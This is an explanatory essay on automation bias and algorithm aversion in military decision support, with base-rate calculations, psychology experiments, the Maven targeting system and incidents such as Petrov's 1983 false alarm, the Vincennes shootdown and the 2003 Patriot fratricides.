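# Automation bias in military decisions and how models of international crises treat it

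## What is automation bias, and where do machines advise commanders?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It affects drivers and airline pilots as well as soldiers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines it through incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. Armed forces encounter it mainly in decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends an assessment or action which a person may accept or reject.

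Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, follow earlier researchers in dividing mistakes caused by automation bias into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an air-defence lieutenant might use a screen that labels every aircraft as hostile, friendly or civilian. The lieutenant makes a commission error by firing at a returning friendly jet because the software labelled it an incoming missile. It is an omission error if the software misses a cruise missile and the lieutenant ignores an observer's radio call because the screen is clear.

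Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative. In this case, the software correctly labels an airliner as civilian, but the lieutenant trusts a gut feeling instead and shoots the plane down. Kahn and colleagues think aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They suggest it gets less attention partly because current AI systems often fail by producing plausible falsehoods, which people are more likely to believe than reject.

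Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy, and sometimes that means trusting the machine almost completely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy carrier fighter. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and pilots are told to keep their hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for it.

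### Why low bias does not mean high aversion

Two separate rates measure automation bias and aversion. The wrong-advice acceptance rate, b, is the share of cases with wrong machine advice in which the person follows it. The right-advice rejection rate, a, is the share of cases with correct machine advice in which the person refuses it. No case counts towards both rates, so training that lowers an officer's b need not raise a.

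Suppose a system issues 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. Suppose also that refusing a right one always leads to a mistake and refusing a wrong one never does. Four invented officers might behave like this:

| Officer | Right advice refused (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | Mistakes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 90 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 |
| Rejects everything | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 90 |
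| Checks, and checks well | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11 |
| Trusts it in the wrong places | 45 of 90 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 53 |

The officer who checks well is low on both rates. Kahn and colleagues make the same point when they say that high automation bias rules out high aversion, but that the absence of bias does not produce aversion. The first claim is true of someone with one settled attitude to the machine. It need not be true of someone who trusts the software on the kind of case where it is weak and overrules it where it is strong. The officer in the bottom row does this, and so does badly on both rates.

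The officer who checks well makes 11 mistakes in the table, one more than the officer who accepts everything. When the system is right nine times in ten, refusing a tenth of its right advice causes more mistakes than catching most of its wrong advice prevents. If the system is right only 80 times in 100, the officer who checks makes 12 mistakes and the officer who accepts everything makes 20. So b alone doesn't show whether an officer relies on a machine too much. That also depends on how accurate the machine is, how well the officer would do without it, and how serious each kind of mistake is, which the table leaves out by counting a wasted patrol and a downed airliner equally.

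### The chain of command

The watch officer, at the bottom of the chain of command, monitors incoming sensor data in an operations room or warning centre and decides whether to alert anyone. Unit commanders, such as a ship's captain or the head of an air-defence battery, are one level up and can often open fire in self-defence without asking permission. Above them are headquarters staffs, which include intelligence analysts and targeting cells, and then the theatre commander, who directs all forces in a region. In the United States, the theatre commander answers to the president through the secretary of defense. People at each level shorten the reports they pass up and the orders they pass down.

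Lower-level command means everyone below the national leader whose judgments reach the leader or commit the leader to an action. For example, a watch officer's judgment reaches the leader as a line in a briefing, and a captain who fires on a foreign aircraft commits the leader to something the leader did not choose.

Commanders first receive machine output as warnings. For example, software may classify a heat signature as a missile launch or infer from troop movements that a neighbour is about to attack. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have already tested programs that predict an adversary's acts of aggression.

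Machines also advise commanders on target identification, where software labels an object in an image or on a radar screen. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive output in its publication *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, in comments accompanying a report by Arthur Holland Michel. A descriptive system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery.

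This kind of prescriptive output is part of course-of-action planning, in which staffs compare possible moves before a commander picks one. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a planning tool made of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The highest-level advice concerns whether to use force at all. Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could shape that decision. In automated self-defence, a machine's own response, for example to a cyber attack, would amount to starting a war. In decision support, people still make the final decision. They think AI has so far contributed to such decisions only indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, and they predict that more direct use is inevitable and close.

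The indirect route is more worrying than it sounds, because a wrong label that a watch officer accepts can reach a leader as a statement of fact, with no trace of the software that produced it. Even a leader who has perfectly calibrated trust in machines, or who never uses them, can then act on someone else's automation bias. According to the ICRC, machine advice is also spreading down into tactical operations, where there is less time to check it.

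### What a "human in the loop" guarantees

Keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance, means that the system cannot complete its action until a person approves it, but how much scrutiny the action gets depends on what that person is able to do in the time available. Kahn argues that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and that a compulsory human step can even raise the risk of accidents by adding to the workload of people under stress. US policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is loose enough to cover both a commander weighing a strike and a pilot keeping their hands off the controls.

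Holland Michel is concerned about one system doing the work of many people. If software merges several analyses into a single proposed plan, the person at the end can only judge whether to trust the software. The ICRC calls the result a rubber stamp. It proposes giving users time to deliberate, a second source to check the output against, and real freedom to disregard it.

### Systems in service in late 2026

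The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The American company Palantir is its main software contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

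The best-known measure of the labour this saves comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison calls for some caution because it sets an exercise against a war. Having fewer staff may also have meant less checking, though perhaps not much less. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. However, people who assemble data by hand sometimes notice errors in it.

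CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Pentagon officials later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The war also increased the number of Maven users, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to the same officials. Every US regional command was using Maven by March, when a Pentagon memo set out plans to give it a permanent place in the budget (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its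 commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Poland signed a contract for it at the end of November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

All of these figures count speed, staff, strikes or users, and none is an error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no accuracy figures. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians increased, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. The timing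 alone does not show that the software caused the increase, but it does count against assuming that faster targeting also harms fewer civilians.

Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary language, and the models look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. American developers began to supply the defence market in earnest in late 2024, when, according to Erskine and Miller, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to provide models through defence-industry partners. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to keep terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use.

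By September 2026, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, a BBC article, republished in Guatemala by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), confirmed that the department had stopped using Claude. A swap like this complicates calibrated trust, because officers who had learned where one model tends to go wrong must learn it again for another. A model's popularity and speed are poor guides to where it goes wrong.

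Far more people use language models for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified tasks, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million at the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok became available on it alongside Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Most of this use is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, which is far removed from decisions to shoot.

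Ukraine uses its own system, Delta, along with GisArta and Kropyva. Kahn and colleagues describe them as tools that pool battlefield sensor data, let users query it and provide algorithmic recommendations. Israel has used software to recommend targets in Gaza.

### From a wrong label to a crisis

A crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a heightened danger of war and have little time to decide. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when it results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent nobody intended or foresaw. Kahn counts inadvertent escalation among the dangers of automation bias, which might lead to it through deliberate acts taken before either national leader has made a decision. For example, software wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to attack, and a theatre commander believes it and moves aircraft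 to safer bases as a precaution. The rival sees the aircraft moving and puts its own missiles on alert.

Scholars of international relations usually study such situations as crisis bargaining, the exchange of demands, threats and concessions between states that may end in a settlement or in war. Much of that work treats each state as a unitary actor, which perceives, decides and acts as one person. In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues suggest that if AI tools do bring bias into military judgment, models of future crises and wars should include decisions at lower levels of command than the theories typically examine. Whether they are right depends on how large the errors are when soldiers and officers work with machine advice, and on whether existing crisis models already include those errors, perhaps under another name. If the models do not, a further question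 is what additional evidence modelers would need to add them.

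## Why do people follow wrong machine advice, and why do they reject right advice?

A watch officer might think a radar contact is probably an airliner, but the software labels it hostile. The officer can check the label, perhaps by calling a second radar station or looking up flight schedules, and then decides whether to keep the original view. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, mostly with civilians such as doctors, recruiters and students.

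An officer's response to machine advice depends partly on whether the officer has already formed a view. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw an AI's opinion of a defendant's guilt before forming their own were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In another, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first became more accurate overall, but wrong advice also influenced them more. Judging first only partly solved the problem, because doctors who did so tended to keep their own diagnosis if the AI's was different, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if its diagnosis matched theirs.

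*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts what the person already thinks. Settling the disagreement takes time and effort, which sometimes leads experts to stop using an advisor altogether. How people respond to advice therefore depends a lot on how hard it is to check.

### When is checking worth it?

Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the harm from acting on wrong advice, exceeds the harm from checking. Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong label sends a patrol out for three hours. Skipping the check then wastes 3.6 minutes of patrol time on average, so a check that delays the patrol by five minutes isn't worth making. If a wrong label could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner, almost any check is worth making unless the delay is also dangerous. A crew that spends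 two minutes checking a contact that might be a missile one minute away could lose the ship.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) turns this rule into a model of office workers checking AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error takes R minutes to repair if the worker catches it and wastes c minutes if the worker misses it. Checking is worth the time only if the machine's error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, that threshold is about 0.85%.

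Above the threshold, a worker who knows the machine's error rate lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the machine is wrong 5% of the time or 30%. As the machine improves, it makes fewer errors, but the worker also checks less, and the two effects cancel out. A better machine therefore makes this worker faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that the worker stops checking. The exact cancellation depends on the formula for finding errors, and it fails under some of the alternatives that Lijo tries.

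Misjudging a machine's error rate wastes time. If a machine is wrong more than 8.5% of the time and a worker believes its error rate is a tenth of the true one, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times the true one loses only 7 minutes, by checking too much. In an office, then, it is safer to distrust the machine too much than too little. That may not hold in air defence, where a few minutes of delay can do far more harm than a few minutes of lost work.

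People also have to check a machine's work many times to learn that checking is unnecessary. Lijo's worker needs 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold. An air-defence unit could collect that many checked labels of airliners, but surprise attacks are too rare for anyone to collect 352 cases.

Deferring to a machine is reasonable when the officer knows roughly how often it is wrong and the likely benefit of checking does not justify the effort or delay. An officer who defers under these conditions will sometimes follow wrong advice without being biased. Deference is biased when the officer overestimates the machine, skips an easy check although the stakes are high, or ignores contrary evidence that is already available.

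*Does AI Help or Harm?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather. Even if the person makes that choice perfectly, the advice can make the final decision worse, because it changes how much more information seems worth gathering. This makes it harder to judge from results alone why people follow wrong advice. Most of the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed measured bias by counting how often people agreed with wrong advice, and that count includes some people who had good reason to agree.

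### What an alert means when attacks are rare

Suppose a warning system detects 95% of attacks, gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods, and watches for an attack that happens in one period out of 1,000. In 100,000 periods it would produce these results:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, so an alert means about a 9% chance of attack. The calculation is (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087.

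An operator could easily read the same alert as near certainty. The manual's figure of 95% is the chance that an attack will trigger an alert, but people often confuse this with the chance that an alert means an attack and forget how rare attacks are, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The system is also right in 99% of all periods, which is misleading because nearly all of those periods are quiet ones in which it gave no alert.

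If the chance of attack in a crisis is already 1 in 20 based on other intelligence, the same alert raises it to 83%. Strong belief in an alert can therefore be reasonable, but the 1 in 20 estimate has to come from a source other than the system that raised the alert.

In peacetime, when about 91% of alerts are false, checking an alert is very valuable. If a second sensor is equally accurate and has unrelated faults, an alert from it raises the chance of attack from 9% to 90%, while no alert lowers it to about 0.5%. But if both sensors feed the same faulty software, a second alert adds very little evidence of an attack.

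A quiet screen is much stronger evidence that there is no attack than an alert is that there is one. The chance that a quiet screen hides an attack is about 1 in 20,000, so an operator who never double-checks one is almost always right. That probably makes omission errors hard to train away. Even a perfect check of a quiet screen is worth making only if missing an attack is at least 20,000 times as bad as having to make the check, which is plainly true for a nuclear strike but probably not for a stray surveillance drone.

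### Accurate machines get less scrutiny

People consistently made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a passage from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) quoted in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study. This is the best-known finding about the effect of a machine's past accuracy. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 of the 890 papers they found from 1983 to 2015. Few of the 40 reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

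*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) that showed how this might work in a command post. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with the distances between units and left the choice to the participant. The other versions ranked all the pairings, offered the top three, or gave only the best one. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

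Correct advice made people more accurate, most of all when the software gave a single best choice. Correct recommendations also made them faster. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in all three versions of the software that ranked or recommended pairings, but not in the version that only listed information. Wrong advice did more harm when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, presumably because people who saw fewer errors were less prepared for them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that machines can safely do most of the gathering and analysis of information, but should have a more limited role in choosing what to do unless they are perfectly reliable.

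Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave the same task to 100 young adults. Participants had ten seconds for each decision and could press a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. They chose correctly about 83% of the time when working alone and about 89% of the time with advice that was right 80% of the time. They therefore did better than if they had accepted all the advice. Some of the gain over working alone may come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first.

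The bias isn't visible in that average. When the advice was always correct, participants scored about 94%. If they did equally well on the correct advice in the 80% round, they got only about 69% of the wrong-advice cases right, about 14 points below their unaided score. The wrong-advice acceptance rate (b) was therefore roughly 30% at most, though the software still helped overall.

More accurate software can reduce errors even if it makes people less careful. If software is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and people accept half of its wrong advice, ten errors get through. If it is wrong in only ten cases, people would have to accept all of its wrong advice for ten errors to get through. But more accurate software can also make decisions worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI advice they received.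 Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI.

Skill at the task partly protects people from following wrong advice. Romeo and Conti report a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 80% to 20% and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. Knowledge of AI also affects reliance, but Romeo and Conti find the broadest agreement on the value of professional experience.

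### Workload, time and the difficulty of checking

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people did only one task, especially in diagnosis and where it was hard to verify that the machine was right. Psychologists had thought it occurred mainly when people did several things at once, but Lyell and Coiera concluded that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. Newer work mostly supports this, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is an exception. Medical students in that study followed wrong alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged, and neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made any difference.

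Time pressure makes it harder to check a machine's advice. In a 40-person experiment covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people with less time for the final decision moved closer to the AI's answer, while those who had longer to look before seeing the advice trusted themselves more. The effect was weaker for spatial reasoning than for estimating how many objects were in a picture. An officer with thirty seconds to decide may therefore defer to a machine more than one with ten minutes, even if both trust it equally.

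Making advice easier to check sometimes helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which people used advice better when the software showed more of its reasoning. Telling them how confident the software was made no difference. Explanations can also lead people into errors. Radiologists who saw a heat map of suspicious areas did better when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they tended to find disease that wasn't there, probably because they looked at the areas the map highlighted. Romeo and Conti think software should push people to do their own checking, for example by prompting them to decide before it displays the advice. In a 199-person experiment on choosing food ingredients, such methods reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less because they took more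 effort.

People can also check a machine's advice in ways that don't catch its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still relied too much on the chatbot. Some asked the chatbot whether its own answer was right. The same fault can then affect both the answer and the check, as when two sensors feed the same faulty software. An officer who asks a planning tool to confirm its own recommendation has the same problem.

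### Blame and money

The consequences in the checking rule fall on the whole force, but an officer may think more about being blamed personally. If an officer overrules a warning and the attack comes, the warning is in the log. An officer who follows a false warning can blame the machine. Fear of blame is therefore a plausible reason to defer, but it can also have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equal. An officer who expects this might hesitate to fire even when the software recommends it.

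There is little direct evidence about the effect of blame. In *Check the box!*, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read a warning that the system could make errors clicked through the detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 12 in the control group. Stressing people's responsibility for the decision raised the average only to about 15, and Romeo and Conti's review reports no significant effect of responsibility on checking. Behaviour varied a lot within each group. The experiment doesn't settle whether blame matters, because stressing responsibility in general is different from threatening to punish someone for ignoring a machine.

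Financial incentives can make people consult an AI somewhat less often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films. In some conditions, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing. In the experiment that reminded people of the money before every question, those who could consult an AI did so on an average of 4.5 questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Their accuracy was 16%, up from 11% without the incentive but still well below the 27% of people who had the same incentive and no AI.

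### Advice from language models

Those experiments, with 3,132 participants, are also among the best recent evidence on language models. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about film details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined only 6%. In a later experiment that displayed the model's advice automatically, the share declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it. Where the researchers measured confidence and no money was at stake, confidence rose from about 30 to 76 while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

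This is only partly bias, since people whose everyday experience of chatbots is good have some reason to expect a right answer. The researchers found that newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People's reduced willingness to say "I don't know" is still worrying for a warning centre, because a watch officer who would once have reported a contact as unidentified might now report a confident identification, and commanders would see no sign of doubt.

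Experts also follow wrong machine advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a leading language model followed its wrong advice in their diagnoses. This study is a closer parallel to military staff work than the film experiments, because those used trivia and tiny payments.

### Why people reject right advice

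People's first impressions of a machine can affect how much they trust it later. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 116 people in which those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. The order affected experts more than novices, and an early mistake could leave experts with lasting distrust. Two equally skilled officers could therefore treat the same software differently because of what happened in their first week with it.

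Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, and an officer who ignores alerts because of them isn't necessarily irrational. In the warning example, an officer who dismissed every alert would be right 999 times out of 1,094, but would also dismiss all 95 real attacks that the system detected. Ignoring alerts becomes algorithm aversion only if the officer has no better information. Quickly checking a second sensor after each alert would keep most of the benefit of the alerts.

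People also reject advice because it contradicts what they already believe. A study of 124 police officers, included in Romeo and Conti's review, found no automation bias. The officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgment and to doubt those that didn't. This pattern can look like trust in one case and aversion in the next. For example, a military officer who expects an attack may accept a false warning and reject a correct all-clear from the same system.

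People's stated opinions of a machine don't reliably predict whether they will reject its advice. In another study, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it anyway.

In five face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2022), participants had help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. They did better with this help than alone, but never matched the system's own accuracy. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that people normally find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. A general warning to trust the system less could have helped them catch some of its errors, but it might also have led them to overrule more of its correct decisions.

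## What do military incidents show?

In an experiment, the researcher knows which advice was wrong, but after a military accident, investigators have to establish what the machine reported, what the crew believed and what they had been ordered to do. Later accounts often don't distinguish between these, so some writers cite the same shootdown as a case of trusting a machine too much and others as a case of ignoring one.

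### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the country's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

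Petrov's job was to pass warnings up to the military leadership, which would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leader. Instead, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He explained in later interviews that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and had flaws, and that the ground radars showed nothing. The radars were separate evidence but weak at first, since they couldn't see a missile until several minutes after its launch. Petrov recalled putting the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused it.

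The small number of missiles was a better reason to doubt the alert than it may seem. In the earlier example of a warning system, an alert raised the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 9%. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show that few. An alert showing five missiles would then leave the chance of attack at about 1 in 1,000, the same as before the alert. An officer could reject that alert and still trust the satellites if they showed a large attack.

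Petrov decided what to tell the officers above him, and he thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. Writers often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but nobody can know whether those officers, and then the Soviet leader, would have believed the warning and ordered a launch. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

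In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Its tapes recorded both what the sensors measured and which buttons the operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare the data with the crew's memories in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The two disagree about the last minute of the flight:

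| Time (GMT) | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Took off; radar detected it 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Tracked it as "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | Climbing, about 40 miles away | An operator saw a military identification code once and announced an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The captain asked to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; the regional commander agreed, but told the ship to warn it first |
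| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire; warnings by radio went unanswered |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | A petty officer began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | Climbing to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it | The captain turned the firing key |

The hostile label came from standing guidance, which ordered US ships in the region to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until they had evidence otherwise. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and the Navy had then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

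The F-14 label began with a machine reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and the airliner was sending a code that both civilian and military aircraft can use. One console briefly picked up a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed the query at Bandar Abbas, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system never registered that code. The operator nevertheless entered the aircraft into Aegis as an F-14, and the system kept that label from then on. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else objected to the label.

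The report that the aircraft was descending came from a petty officer whose screen showed it climbing. Investigators concluded that he couldn't have been reading from the screen. They thought that stress had led him to perceive what he expected from an attacking fighter, which the medical experts called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own screen, which also showed a climb. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching the gunboats on a large shared display that could not show altitude.

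Later accounts disagree about what Aegis did. Kahn and colleagues write in their comparison of air-defence systems that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off, and that the crew failed to recognise this. According to an analysis in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Aegis itself mistook the airliner for a fighter. The official investigation supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. It measured the aircraft's position, speed and height correctly, but people had to decide what the aircraft was.

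The Vincennes incident is a poor example of algorithm aversion because, although the crew overlooked correct altitude data, Aegis did not advise them against firing and nobody on board decided to overrule it. The F-14 label is closer to automation bias, since the operator treated a single stray reading as an identification. The most harmful failure was probably trust in colleagues, because two people repeated a claim that either could have quickly checked.

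The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, and if he was right, the crew might have fired even if it had read its screens correctly. He reasoned that the captain would still have had less than five minutes to decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft that was closing fast and not answering.

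Crowe himself had repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first told the public that the plane was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at 400 to 475. The ship's report to its regional commander had also described a descent. So a petty officer's false report had apparently become the official American account of why the ship fired.

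Iran's leaders treated the shootdown as deliberate. According to The Forge, Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The shootdown did not lead to a wider war between the two countries, but Iran's reaction shows that the other side may give little weight to an explanation based on confusion in a control room.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the Navy would respond by modifying the displays and giving Aegis operators psychological tests. Nobody was disciplined, and the defence secretary told Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure he had reported.

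### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's counterpart to Aegis, is a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew queried its transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, believing a missile was heading for their battery. A British inquiry later found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. These are much clearer commission errors than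 the Vincennes case because the system misidentified a specific target and people did not overrule it.

They were also doing roughly what the Army had taught them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, in which Patriot fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. The Army chose this default because a ballistic missile leaves an operator very little time to act. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and criticized its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics also faulted the training for relying on rote drills instead of practising judgment. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

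In some of the incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve each shot, and an operator still approved an attack on a misidentified aircraft.

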